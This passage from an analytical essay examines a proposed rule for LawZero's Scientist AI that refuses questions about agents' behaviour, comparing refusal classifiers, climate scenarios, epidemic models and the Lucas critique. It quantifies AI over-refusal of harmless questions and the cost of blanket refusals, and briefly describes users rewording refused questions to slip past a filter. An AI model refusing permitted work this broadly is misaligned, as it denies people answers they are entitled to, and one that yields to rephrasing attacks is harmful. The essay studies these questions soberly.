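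Stipulation leaves a problem unsolved. "Will the gates be open at noon?" is about an operator's decision at one dam and about a float at the other. A filter can't distinguish these cases from the question alone. It also needs information about how each dam works, and for a less famous dam that information may be missing, which would make the classification a guess.

### What existing filters get wrong

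No test of the agent rule is available, so the closest evidence comes from systems that screen for dangerous science, which is an easier task because the category is narrower.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that check a chatbot's conversations against written rules about what it may discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they wrongly flagged 1.50 per cent of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test, and 26.05 per cent of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. The paper attributes the difference to the classifiers' limited expertise, and finds that larger classifiers generally make fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness. Greater knowledge should also help an agent filter with the dams, but not with the share price, where the difficulty is in the rule.

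Detection rates also vary widely. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. The strictest group refused at least 95 per cent of the time, while seven models refused between 9 and 73 per cent. For Anthropic's models, the refusals came from a content filter outside the model.

*BioFirewall* (2026) measured both kinds of error by giving models biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4 per cent of the toxins and 6.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the toxins, 82.8 per cent, but also 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't refuse any sequences. These are the models' own refusals, which are not quite the same as a separate classifier's verdicts, and *BioFirewall* warns that a refusal doesn't prove the model recognised a hazard.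 But judging by these figures, 95 per cent detection with few false alarms would be a good result for an agent filter.

Measuring those rates would also require an answer key, and the key depends on which test is used. Suppose a filter applies the action test perfectly to the twelve questions in the table, but a reviewer grades it by the naming test. The filter refuses three of the six questions the reviewer wanted refused and three of the six the reviewer wanted allowed. By that key it does no better than chance, although it made no mistakes under the action test.

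### A million questions

Even with an agreed definition and an accurate filter, a large share of refusals can be mistakes if agent questions are rare. *ConformalGuard* (2026) makes this point about email. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent might send 500 legitimate messages a day to human reviewers, and at 1.5 per cent it would send 750. That increase is easy to miss in a test with equal numbers of good and bad messages.

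Suppose that the public asks a world model 1,000,000 questions, of which 5 per cent, or 50,000, are agent questions. The filter catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the rest. It then

- refuses 0.95 × 50,000 = 47,500 agent questions and misses 2,500,
- wrongly refuses 0.02 × 950,000 = 19,000 other questions.

There are 66,500 refusals altogether, and 19,000 ÷ 66,500, or about 29 per cent, are mistakes. If an agent filter performed only as well as the two Claude models did on biological sequences, the proportion would be much higher:

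| Caught / wrongly refused | Agent questions missed | Other questions wrongly refused | Mistakes as a share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 2% | 2,500 | 19,000 | 29% |
| 76.4% / 6.6% (as Opus 4.8) | 11,800 | 62,700 | 62% |
| 82.8% / 37.6% (as Sonnet 5) | 8,600 | 357,200 | 90% |

LawZero could make the filter more lenient, which would reduce wrong refusals but let more agent questions through. The harm would depend on who was asking. Most of the 2,500 missed questions would come from people who didn't know the rule existed, and answering them would do little harm. A determined user, however, could reword a refused question and ask again. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, he would be more likely than not to get an answer within fourteen attempts.

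The assumption that 5 per cent of questions are about agents may suit a tool for chemists and physicists, but it is far too low for a general forecasting service, because the action test ruled out half of the questions in the table. If half of the million questions were about agents, the first filter in the table above would correctly refuse 475,000 questions and wrongly refuse 10,000. Only 2 per cent of refusals would be mistakes, but the service would refuse nearly half of its questions.

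Most of the correct refusals would protect nobody. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 50,000 agent questions in the earlier example comes from somebody who means harm. If the filter catches these 50 at the same rate as the others, it stops 47 or 48 of them and refuses 66,500 questions in total, about 1,400 for each dangerous one it stops. Better sorting would improve this ratio only a little, since a perfect filter would still refuse 50,000 questions to stop 50.

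## Climate and epidemic models that assume human behaviour

Climate scientists have worked for decades under a self-imposed restriction much like the agent rule. They calculate how much the planet will warm if people emit a given amount of greenhouse gas, but mostly decline to predict how much people will emit. Epidemiologists likewise often assume a level of human contact rather than predict it. Both fields therefore give conditional answers to questions that the choice test would refuse, and their experience helps show how well such answers serve the people who need them.

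### Warming along a given path

A climate projection begins with a story about society, covering population, economic growth, technology and climate policy. Economic models turn the story into yearly emissions and land use, and climate models calculate the resulting temperatures. Only the first step involves people. Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the emission paths for the next cycle of reports by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. They note that many different societies could produce similar emissions, and climate modellers don't need to know which one did. The modellers calculate the effect of do(emissions follow this path), in the notation used for the dam.

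The IPCC's 2021 report used five main emissions paths. On the lowest, carbon dioxide emissions fall to net zero around 2050, and the world is very likely (a probability of at least 90 per cent) to be 1.0 to 1.8 °C warmer in 2081–2100 than in 1850–1900. On the highest, SSP5-8.5, emissions roughly double by 2050 and the very likely range is 3.3 to 5.7 °C. These probabilities account for uncertainty about the climate, such as how clouds respond to warming, but not about what people will do. The IPCC gives no probabilities for the paths themselves. It drafted a sentence saying that the likelihood of individual scenarios was "not part of this assessment", but replaced it with a description of why emissions differ between scenarios.

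### How much of the uncertainty comes from people

In 2009 the climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton divided the uncertainty about future climate into natural variability, disagreement between climate models, and the choice of emissions path. For global temperature, the choice of path matters little over the next decade or two but a great deal by the end of the century. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so two paths have to differ for a long time before they lead to different temperatures. The paths also start close together, and Van Vuuren and colleagues expect them to stay within a fairly narrow range until 2030.

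The IPCC's ranges allow a rough version of the calculation for 2081–2100. Take the lowest path, the highest, and an intermediate one with a range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C. Treat each range as the middle 90 per cent of a bell curve, and give the three paths equal weight. The variance between the paths is then 1.61, and the average variance within a path is 0.26, so the share that comes from the choice of path is

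1.61 ÷ (1.61 + 0.26) = 0.86.

Giving the paths equal weights is a guess about what people will do. If the intermediate path has an 80 per cent chance and the others 10 per cent each, the share of the uncertainty due to human choices falls to 70 per cent. Calculating that share requires assuming how likely each choice is, even if only that all are equally likely.

The share of projection uncertainty that comes from people also depends on the climate models. *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) updated the 2009 analysis and found that the newest generation of models often disagreed more than the previous one, partly because the newer models warm faster on average. When the models disagree more, people account for a smaller share of the uncertainty.

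The date in the question therefore matters a great deal for a world model under the agent rule. Its answers about global temperature in 2035 would be nearly the same for every path, so the user would lose little by not knowing which one people will take, but its answers for 2090 would range from 1.0 to 5.7 °C.

### Whether to give the paths probabilities

Climate scientists have argued for a quarter of a century about whether to assign probabilities to emission scenarios. In 2001 Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* that the IPCC had published a wide range of scenarios without saying how likely any of them were. He argued that planners need probabilities and that users will make up their own if experts do not supply them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies,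 and that nothing comparable exists for society's choices over a century.

In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that many people treated the highest emissions path as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policy, although its designers had meant it to explore an extreme. Van Vuuren and colleagues have now dropped SSP5-8.5 as implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions.

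*On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, reports that the American president responded by saying a UN committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" This fails as a criticism of the climate calculation, because a statement about what happens if emissions double does not become wrong when emissions don't double. But the response was predictable from anyone who had mistaken the emissions path for a forecast, as Schneider had warned people would.

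The new set has seven paths. In the highest, governments roll back climate policy. In a middle one, policies stay as they stood in 2025, and the lowest keeps warming as close to 1.5 °C as its designers think feasible. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect the paths to lead to warming of about 1.5 to almost 3.5 °C in 2100. Those are central estimates, and warming could still exceed 4 °C if the climate proves more sensitive than expected, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from the IAMC, the consortium of modellers who produce emission scenarios.

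Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, arguing that these would require subjective judgements on which the field does not agree. Yet they require every path to be plausible, which they define as having a "non-negligible likelihood", and they expect the highest and lowest paths to be less likely than those in between. These are still predictions about people, though vaguer than probabilities. A critic at AEI, an American think tank, objects that without a formal assessment of plausibility nobody can tell how the modellers chose the highest path. The objection is fair, and it would apply equally to a world model that offered users a menu of assumptions about behaviour, because whoever wrote the menu would have to decide which behaviour was worth including.

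A world model could also accidentally reveal the probabilities of the paths, as the expected lake level revealed the dam operator's intentions. To work out the probabilities of three paths, a user would normally need two overall figures, such as the expected warming and the chance of passing 3 °C, along with the same figures for each path. The IPCC avoids this by giving no overall figure. A world model could do the same, but it would then have to refuse the simple question "How warm will it be in 2090?"

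### An epidemic in which nobody reacts

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published Report 9 on Covid-19. The team had little data on the new virus, so it adapted a simulation of individual people built for influenza, as *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* describes. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* quotes the report's estimates of about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States in an "unmitigated epidemic". With moderate measures, the estimates fell to about 250,000 in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States. For the strongest measures, *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* gives a range of 5,600 to 48,000 for Great Britain. The estimated deaths in Great Britain could therefore differ by a factor of about ninety, depending on what people and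 governments did.

The figure of 510,000 deaths assumed that governments would do nothing and that people would go on meeting one another as usual while hospitals filled up, which the team itself called unlikely. The figure is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast, and a later section applies this use of conditional answers to AI agents. The British government based decisions about controls on the team's work, so the figure also helped to make its own assumption false. Comparing 510,000 with the number who actually died therefore does not test the model.

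Another of Ferguson's estimates is harder to judge. On 25 March he told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably not exceed about 20,000 with "effectively a lockdown" and intense social distancing. By May, *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* was forecasting 44,000 to 51,000 deaths by mid-June. The model may have underestimated the virus, or people may have kept to the lockdown less than the estimate assumed, and the death toll alone can't show which. Transport data suggest that the lockdown began to weaken in mid-April.

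A fair test would put people's actual behaviour into the model and check whether it produced the actual number of deaths. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* argues that SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group, could have done this for earlier policy changes, using recorded population movements, but never did.

### Letting the people in a model react

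The standard epidemic model, called SEIR, moves people from susceptible to exposed, then to infectious and finally to recovered. A transmission rate, β, sets how fast infectious people infect others. *Formulating human risk response in epidemic models* (2024), a review of 37 papers, distinguishes two ways of including behaviour. Modellers can set β from outside, with one value before a lockdown and another during it. Or they can let β change within the model as the disease gets worse. In one version of the second approach,

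β = β₀ ÷ (1 + ζ × deaths per day),

where β₀ is the rate before anyone reacts and ζ measures how strongly people respond to deaths. If ζ is 0.05, transmission halves at 20 deaths a day and falls to a sixth at 100. If ζ is 0, nobody reacts and the model is an ordinary SEIR model again.

In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted four models to Covid deaths in 19 American states and Washington, DC, between March and July 2020. Three of the models included people's reaction to the epidemic, and each of these fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places than the one that left it out. The model without the reaction underestimated how contagious the virus was, typically by 1.26 new infections per case. It also overestimated how many people would eventually catch the virus, typically by 3 percentage points and by almost 8 in Wisconsin.

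Both mistakes come from fitting one transmission rate to the whole wave. The true rate was high at first and fell as people became careful, so a single compromise rate is too low for the start and too high for the later months, when the modelled wave can end only by running out of people to infect. Pant and colleagues also proved that, if two such epidemics start out equally contagious, the one in which people react can never infect more people in total. But these results concern past deaths, and a model can fit the past well and still forecast badly.

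### Reaction times and forecasts

Fixed assumptions about behaviour should work well when people react slowly to the outcome, and fail when people react within the forecast period. Suppose infections double every week for two weeks, then stay level because people react. A forecast that assumes no reaction is right for the first two weeks, but four times too high after four weeks and 64 times too high after eight.

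Wrong assumptions about behaviour make climate projections inaccurate more slowly than epidemic projections. If today's emissions warm the planet by 0.02 °C a year and governments unexpectedly halve them tomorrow, a projection that assumed no change will be 0.1 °C too high after ten years and 0.75 °C too high after 75. Governments react immediately in this example, so slow reactions can't fully explain the difference. Another reason is that errors about emissions add up year by year, whereas errors about contacts multiply.

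Forecasts over a few weeks fit the explanation fairly well. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, forecast deaths up to four weeks ahead during the first wave in nine places, from Chicago to Jakarta. One model took its contact levels from Google's data on people's movements and held them at the last observed level throughout the forecast. In the other two, people reacted to reported deaths. The team divided each model's error by that of a baseline that repeats the latest weekly figure. The median ratio was 0.67 for the model with fixed contacts, and 0.64 and 0.83 for the two with reactions. Over four weeks, a fixed assumption based on fresh data did almost as well as the better model with reactions.

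The fixed assumption performed worse than even the baseline in Bogotá. Early in 2020, people there had begun to move about less, but cases and deaths still rose, so the movement data were a poor guide to infection. The comparison also does not show how an ordinary SEIR model would have done, because the baseline does not model an epidemic.

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) made that comparison over longer periods in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*. They built a simple model in which transmission falls as the perceived risk of death rises, and used it to forecast weekly deaths in American states and territories up to 20 weeks ahead, from 46 starting dates. They then repeated the forecasts without this response to risk. The full model beat the median of the forecasts from 61 other models submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The version without the response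 did worse than that median and worse than most of the individual models. However, they built their model after the events and acknowledge that hindsight probably helped them.

People's reactions also explain why a forecast that repeats the latest figure is surprisingly hard to beat. People become careful when deaths rise and relax when deaths fall, which tends to bring the epidemic back to the point where each case causes about one more and the numbers stay level. A forecast of no change in deaths therefore partly accounts for these reactions, although it contains no model of them.

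The most direct test used simulated epidemics, for which the right answer is known. *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* (Osi and Ghaffarzadegan, 2024) simulated 100 epidemics in which people react to deaths after a delay. It fitted models to the first 60, 120 or 365 days and forecast deaths for the following year. The table gives each forecast's error relative to that of the model that includes this reaction and was fitted to 60 days.

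| Data used | No reaction | Reaction | Reaction, plus data on contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 11% lower | reference | 8% lower |
| 120 days | 93% higher | 36% lower | 79% lower |
| 365 days | 36% lower | 82% lower | 82% lower |

In forecasts made after 120 days, once the first wave had passed, ignoring the reaction tripled the error, as the timing explanation predicts. That explanation doesn't account for the 60-day result. The simulated people reacted during the forecast year in that case too, yet the model without a reaction did slightly better. Both models forecast poorly. After 60 days people had hardly begun to react, so the deaths gave almost no information about how strongly they would, and the estimate used in the model with a reaction was often far off.

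When people react within the forecast period, a fixed assumption about their behaviour is unreliable, but modellers can improve on it only if they can measure the reaction. Data on contacts helped most after 120 days and added nothing after a year. The model that includes a reaction had an advantage in the experiment, because Osi and Ghaffarzadegan used the same model to create the epidemics. Real people may react in ways that no simple formula captures.

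Climate projections for 2100 look less secure by this standard, because people have decades to react. Van Vuuren and colleagues assume in all their paths that climate change does no damage to society, so floods and heatwaves never change policy. They acknowledge that this matters most for the highest paths, where the damage would be greatest. The assumption is like that of an epidemic model in which people don't react to deaths. The calculated warming for a given path is still valid, but the path itself becomes a poor forecast, as SSP5-8.5 did.

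### A record of conditional projections

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combined projections from several teams, has had its conditional answers checked more thoroughly than most groups have. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examines the 14 rounds of projections that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022, most of which looked three to twelve months ahead. Each round had four scenarios, usually made by combining high and low values for two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spread. Howerton and colleagues graded the assumptions separately from the projections, a step missing from the argument over Ferguson's figure of 20,000.

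Nineteen of the hub's pairs of high and low assumptions could be checked, and in 14 the actual value fell between the two for at least half of the period. All five failures were about how many people would get vaccinated, while all eight pairs about the virus and immunity succeeded. The hub had more trouble anticipating people's behaviour than it had anticipating variants it already knew about. In three rounds it also made assumptions about public-health measures, but there was no data to check them.

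However, unanticipated variants did the most to make the scenarios outdated. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not included became dominant, on average 22 weeks after the start. Conditional answers can therefore go out of date for reasons unrelated to agents.

When the assumptions were close to the truth, the projections were useful, with errors 39 to 58 per cent smaller than those of a forecast that the numbers would stay the same. But they were overconfident, since ranges meant to contain the truth 95 per cent of the time did so about 79 per cent of the time. They also correctly identified only 24 per cent of the weeks in which cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising. Howerton and colleagues picked out the realistic scenarios afterwards, whereas a hospital manager in 2021 had four projections and no probabilities for the scenarios behind them.

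The hub's best and worst rounds fit the timing explanation. It did worst on the Delta wave of 2021, and Howerton and colleagues list people's response to the lull in early summer among the likely reasons, along with vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast. It did especially well on the first Omicron wave, when behaviour was relatively stable. The virus had also changed, so we can't tell from these two waves how much of the difference in performance was due to behaviour.

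### Stating a reaction as an assumption

A conditional answer can allow for changes in behaviour. A health ministry could tell a world model to assume that transmission halves once deaths reach 20 a day, and ask how many people would die over the next six months. The agent rule should allow this, because the ministry supplies the assumption about behaviour and the model only works out the consequences. The answer would also avoid the error that multiplies when a forecast assumes nobody reacts.

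The ministry still needs a figure for how strongly people will react to rising deaths, and the interface would refuse to predict it because that is an agent question. But the rule covers only what agents will do or would do, so the ministry could ask how much contacts fell during the last wave and enter the answer as an assumption. After a first wave, this would recover much of the refused forecast, unless a new policy changed how people react. Before a first wave, there is no past figure to ask for. An unrestricted world model could at least estimate the reaction from earlier epidemics and general knowledge of human behaviour, but with the restricted model the ministry would have to guess.

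## Economic forecasts and people's responses to policy

A health ministry can assume that people will react to the next wave as they did to the last one if their way of reacting has not changed. Economic policy often changes how people react. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that the main forecasting models of the time gave no useful information about the effects of new policies, however well they forecast the next few months. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, matters for the agent rule because it applies to questions that look like outcome questions, such as what happens to output if a central bank allows more inflation.

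### Expectations that change with the policy

The models Lucas criticised consisted of equations estimated from past data, such as one linking household spending to income. Each equation summarises people's decisions, which depend partly on their expectations. If a new policy changes those expectations, people decide differently and the old equation no longer fits.

Suppose that the output gap, the percentage by which an economy's output exceeds its normal level, is

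output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For years inflation varies between 1 and 3 per cent, and everyone expects 2 per cent. An economist who has no data on expectations fits a line to the record and finds

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

Inflation of 5 per cent raises output above normal only until people come to expect it, although the line, which fits perfectly, implies a permanent gain of 1.5 per cent. The gap is 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 1.5 at first, but 0.5 × (5 − 5) = 0 once people expect 5 per cent. If expectations move half of the remaining distance each year, the gap is 1.5 in the first year, 0.75 in the second and less than 0.2 in the fourth. Once people expect 5 per cent, bringing inflation back to 2 per cent would push output 1.5 per cent below normal until expectations fell again.

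In Lucas's own version, even the 0.5 can change. A producer who sees the price of her goods rise can't tell at first whether all prices are rising, which is no reason to produce more, or only hers, which is. She judges from experience. If τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected, the coefficient is

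β × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²),

where β measures how strongly producers respond to a rise that they know is theirs alone. With β at 1 and equal variances, the coefficient is 0.5. If erratic policy triples σ², producers learn to pay less attention to rising prices, and it falls to 0.25.

Lucas also reworked an estimate of how much a tax credit for buying equipment would raise investment. The estimate assumed that firms would treat the credit as permanent. But governments offer such credits to fight recessions, and firms that expect one to end will hurry to buy while it lasts. The true effect is larger than the estimate by a factor of

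(1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)) ÷ (r + δ),

where r is the cost of capital, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, q is the chance that a credit not on offer this year will be on offer next year, and p is the chance that an existing one will continue. Lucas set r at 0.14 and δ at 0.15. For a credit that lasts a year and returns after five years on average (p = 0, q = 0.2), the factor is about 4.5. The effect of a tax credit today therefore depends heavily on what firms believe about future governments.

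Robert Lucas thought that some economic forecasting could work. Forecasters keep re-estimating their equations, so gradual changes do little harm to forecasts over a few months. He also thought that economists could predict the effects of a policy rule that the government announces and the public understands. But he thought that no present or conceivable future model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced policies. If he was right, even an unrestricted world model would be of little use for forecasting the effects of such policies, and users would lose little if a model refused to do it.

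### How much the critique matters in practice

Early evidence suggested that the problem was small. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They found almost no evidence for the critique, and many studies in which an estimated relation passed tests it should have failed if Lucas was right.

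Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, offers an explanation. He simulated an economy of forward-looking people in which the central bank changed its policy about as much as the US Federal Reserve had in recent decades. He then fitted a model without expectations to the simulated data, and its equations hardly changed. A formula from one of his simpler models helps to show why. If people are moderately forward-looking, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate lowers output in the next period by

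0.05 ÷ (0.905 + 0.05g)

per cent, where g is how strongly the central bank responds to the output gap. Doubling g from 0.5 to 1 changes the effect only from 0.054 to 0.052, which would be very hard to detect in real data.

Other simulations have found larger effects. In *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, Surico and Lubik (2010) simulated an economy in which the central bank at first responded so weakly to inflation that people's expectations did not determine a single path for the economy. When the bank changed its policy, both the estimated equations and the typical size of their errors changed. Both teams based the policy change on the Federal Reserve's history, so their results probably differ because they assumed different economies.

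Economists also defend using past relations for small policy changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites the argument that the public would take a long time to notice a modest change, so the old relations should hold in the meantime. This defence fails if the central bank keeps surprising people in the same direction, because they will eventually spot the pattern.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, propose a more general method. Economists measure what happened when a central bank departed from its usual policy, or when news arrived that it would do so later. They then combine these effects to work out what a different policy rule would do. McKay and Wolf prove that the results are robust to the Lucas critique in a broad family of models. The proof requires, among other conditions, that policy affect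 people only through the path they expect interest rates to take. This condition would fail if, for example, an unexpected rate cut also convinced people that the central bank knew of trouble ahead. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) builds on the result but describes its own version as a limit on when the method applies, "rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique".

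All these methods start from facts about the past. The agent rule lets users request those facts, but they would help much less with a policy unlike any before it.

### Simulated households and AI forecasters

The critique might not apply to an AI system that predicted how people would revise their decisions, instead of assuming that they would keep their old habits. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) built a simulated economy whose households learned how much to work and spend from American survey data for 2014–2018. Its one-year forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8 per cent of actual output, consumption and productive capital, but it did not predict the slump of 2020. When the team imposed an 8 per cent cut in planned working hours for that year, simulated output fell and then grew by 5.20 per cent in 2021, compared with actual growth of 6.08 per cent.

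Mi and colleagues cite Lucas, but their simulated households keep the same decision rule when the government changes policy. The households respond to lower taxes, but only in ways learned from 2014–2018 data. This weakens one of the paper's most striking results. A language model that tried out tax policies in the simulation generally chose lower income taxes, and simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.89 per cent higher than when it chose without the simulation. The gain came through a 13.29 per cent rise in hours worked. But the household model predicts changes in hours poorly. On data from 2020–2024, its typical error was 94 per cent of the standard deviation of the actual changes. Guessing the average change every time would have given an error of 100 per cent.

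Language models can also predict households' responses directly. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 32 tasks from six American surveys. In 14 of the tasks, households face an outside change, such as a tax rebate or a job loss. On the numerical tasks among these 14, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had an error 13.6 per cent lower than that of a forecast that households would not respond. A conventional statistical model's error was about 21 per cent lower than that of the same forecast, but the model had trained on households that had already faced the same change, and a government considering a new policy has no such data.

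The language models tended to exaggerate people's responses. One task was to predict how much of a permanent 10 per cent rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household answered 5 per cent, while three leading models predicted 30 to 40 per cent. Total spending depends on the average response, not the median, so the error in a forecast of total spending could be smaller. Even so, a government that relied on these models could badly overestimate how much a tax cut would stimulate the economy.

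Huang and colleagues also trained a small language model on the 18 tasks without an outside change, and averaged 16 predictions for each household. The model's error was 13 per cent below that of a no-change forecast on numerical tasks of the kind it had trained on, but 13 per cent above it on numerical tasks with an outside change. Training improved the model's results on both kinds of task, and the tasks differ in other ways. Still, the gap is what one would expect from Lucas's argument, since the model's good record of predicting ordinary behaviour did not carry over to new circumstances.

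In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models play taxpayers who periodically vote on who sets the taxes. The paper argues that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules evolve with the economy. But voting lets the simulated taxpayers influence policy, while the Lucas critique is about how people change their behavior when policy changes. Only a comparison with real taxpayers could show whether the simulated ones respond correctly.

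### A budget office that does not predict Congress

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, partly follows the agent rule. CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its baseline shows what would happen if current laws on taxes and spending "generally remained unchanged". CBO does not predict what Congress will do; it assumes a set of laws, much as climate scientists assume an emissions path. But it models how households and firms respond to those laws, including how much they work and invest.

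This became awkward when large tax cuts from 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. CBO's 2024 forecast assumed that they would expire, while outside forecasters gave some weight to an extension. CBO projected that federal revenue would rise from 17.2 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 18.0 per cent by 2027, which it attributed partly to the expiry. It also projected a modest fall in labour supply, because higher tax rates make work less rewarding. In July 2025 Congress extended most of the cuts.

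Readers could already see the possible cost of an extension in May 2024, when CBO's *Budgetary Outcomes Under Alternative Assumptions About Spending and Revenues* set out ten departures from the baseline. Grant Thornton's *CBO pegs cost of TCJA extension at $4.6 trillion* reports that CBO estimated the cost of extending the expiring provisions at $4.6 trillion over ten years, up from $3.5 trillion a year earlier. A reader who thought an extension 80 per cent likely could add 0.8 × 4.6, or about $3.7 trillion, to the baseline deficits.

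By February 2026, CBO had raised its projection of total deficits for 2026–2035 by only $1.4 trillion, or 6 per cent, compared with January 2025. Larger errors had partly cancelled out. CRFB's *February 2026 CBO Baseline Webinar*, from a think tank that studies the federal budget, breaks down the effects of policy changes:

| Change since January 2025 | Effect on deficits, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| The 2025 act that extended the tax cuts | +$4.7 trillion |
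| Higher tariffs | −$3.0 trillion |
| Tougher immigration policy | +$0.5 trillion |
| Remaining policy changes | −$0.2 trillion |
| **Total** | **+$2.0 trillion** |

Other revisions account for the difference between $2.0 trillion and $1.4 trillion. The advance estimate of $4.6 trillion is close to the act's $4.7 trillion partly by luck, because the act contained many other measures and the two figures cover different ten-year periods. The estimate showed readers how much was at stake in one decision by Congress, but it couldn't prepare them for the tariffs.

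Not all of CBO's errors come from declining to predict Congress. CBO found that its June 2024 projections for the 2025 fiscal year underestimated revenue by 6 per cent and spending by 2 per cent. That fiscal year ended in September, before the tax cuts were due to expire.

CBO refuses to predict Congress, and its baseline doesn't reveal a hidden prediction, because it isn't an average over what Congress might do. But a reader could compare the baseline with a forecast from someone who does predict Congress, and work out that forecaster's prediction. If an extension would add $4.6 trillion to deficits, and a bank expected deficits $3.2 trillion above the baseline but agreed with CBO about everything except the extension, the bank's implied probability of an extension would be 3.2 ÷ 4.6, or about 70 per cent. An interface that refuses questions about agents can't control what users learn elsewhere.

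The Lucas critique raises a deeper difficulty for this partial refusal, because a forecaster that declines to predict Congress must still assume something about what firms expect Congress to do in order to predict the firms. Firms decide what to buy this year partly by guessing what Congress will do next year. In 2024 they could immediately deduct 60 per cent of the cost of certain investments, a share that was due to fall to zero in 2027, according to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing*. A firm that expected the deduction to disappear had a reason to buy equipment early, but one that expected Congress to restore it could wait.

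### Forecasts that change what people do

People respond to forecasts as well as to policies, as the dam operator did when she read the forecast for the lake. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in a 2020 paper on machine learning. Fornasiere and colleagues treat the Lucas critique as an earlier discovery of the same problem. Performative prediction and the Lucas critique are closest when a government acts on a forecast. A government that trusts the fitted line in the inflation example will accept 5 per cent inflation to gain output, and that decision will make the line wrong. Lucas thought something similar had happened by the mid-1970s. The estimated equations had roughly predicted the first phase of the decade's inflation, but not how that inflation would shift the equations themselves.

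Suppose that a forecaster publishes a wheat price every spring, and that farmers plant more when the forecast is high. The autumn price, in dollars per tonne, is

price = 360 − 0.8 × forecast.

A forecast of 250 leads to a large harvest and a price of 160. If the forecaster publishes 160 the next spring, farmers plant less and the price rises to 232. If the forecaster keeps using each autumn's price as the next forecast, the price falls to 174, rises to 220, and gradually approaches 200, the only forecast that comes true.

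If farmers react more strongly, so that the price is 440 − 1.2 × forecast, 200 is still the only correct forecast, but this method no longer finds it. A forecast of 210 leads to a price of 188. Using each price as the next year's forecast then gives prices of 214 and 183, and the swings keep growing. A forecaster can therefore learn from past errors without a theory of farmers only if they react weakly. Otherwise, the forecaster needs to know how they react and work out the consistent price in advance.

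The right answer also depends on how many people receive it. Suppose the reaction is the weaker one and a newspaper has told every farmer to expect 250. If a single farmer privately asks a world model for the autumn price, the right answer is 160, because his own planting will hardly affect the price. If thousands of farmers ask and believe that answer, they will plant less and the price will be 232. A model that answers the public therefore has to predict how widely its answers will spread, even when each user asks only about wheat. It could avoid this by giving the price for a stated harvest, but then the farmers would have to guess what the others will plant.

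### Prices and demand as agent questions

Lucas described supply and demand functions as the decision rules of people in the economy. On this view, any forecast of a price or of total sales summarises predictions about agents. LawZero's rule against questions about agents' behaviour does not make clear whether it covers such forecasts. But the overview that proposes the rule lists "Will implementing this policy decrease carbon emissions?" among the questions that Scientist AI should help to answer. A carbon tax, for example, reduces emissions when people respond by driving less and companies by burning less coal. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore either overlooked a conflict or did not mean the rule to cover aggregate outcomes.

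There is a good case for allowing questions about aggregates, because a forecast of national petrol sales or bus passenger numbers is of very little use to a manipulator. But an exemption would be hard to define. Thousands of farms and buyers determine the price of wheat, while a single company may set the price of a patented drug, so "What will it cost in June?" is an agent question only for the drug. A market price can also reveal an individual decision. For example, the expected yield on a short-term government bond just after a central bank meeting is strong evidence of how the committee is likely to vote.

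Some aggregate predictions are dangerous even though they identify no individual. A user might ask what share of a bank's deposits customers would withdraw in a day if a rumour spread that the bank was failing. The answer would help somebody planning to start the rumour. If the agent rule exempted aggregates, the model would have to refuse this question under the harm threshold.

The action test, which refuses questions about an agent's action, and the choice test, which refuses any question whose answer depends on people's choices, give very different results in economics:

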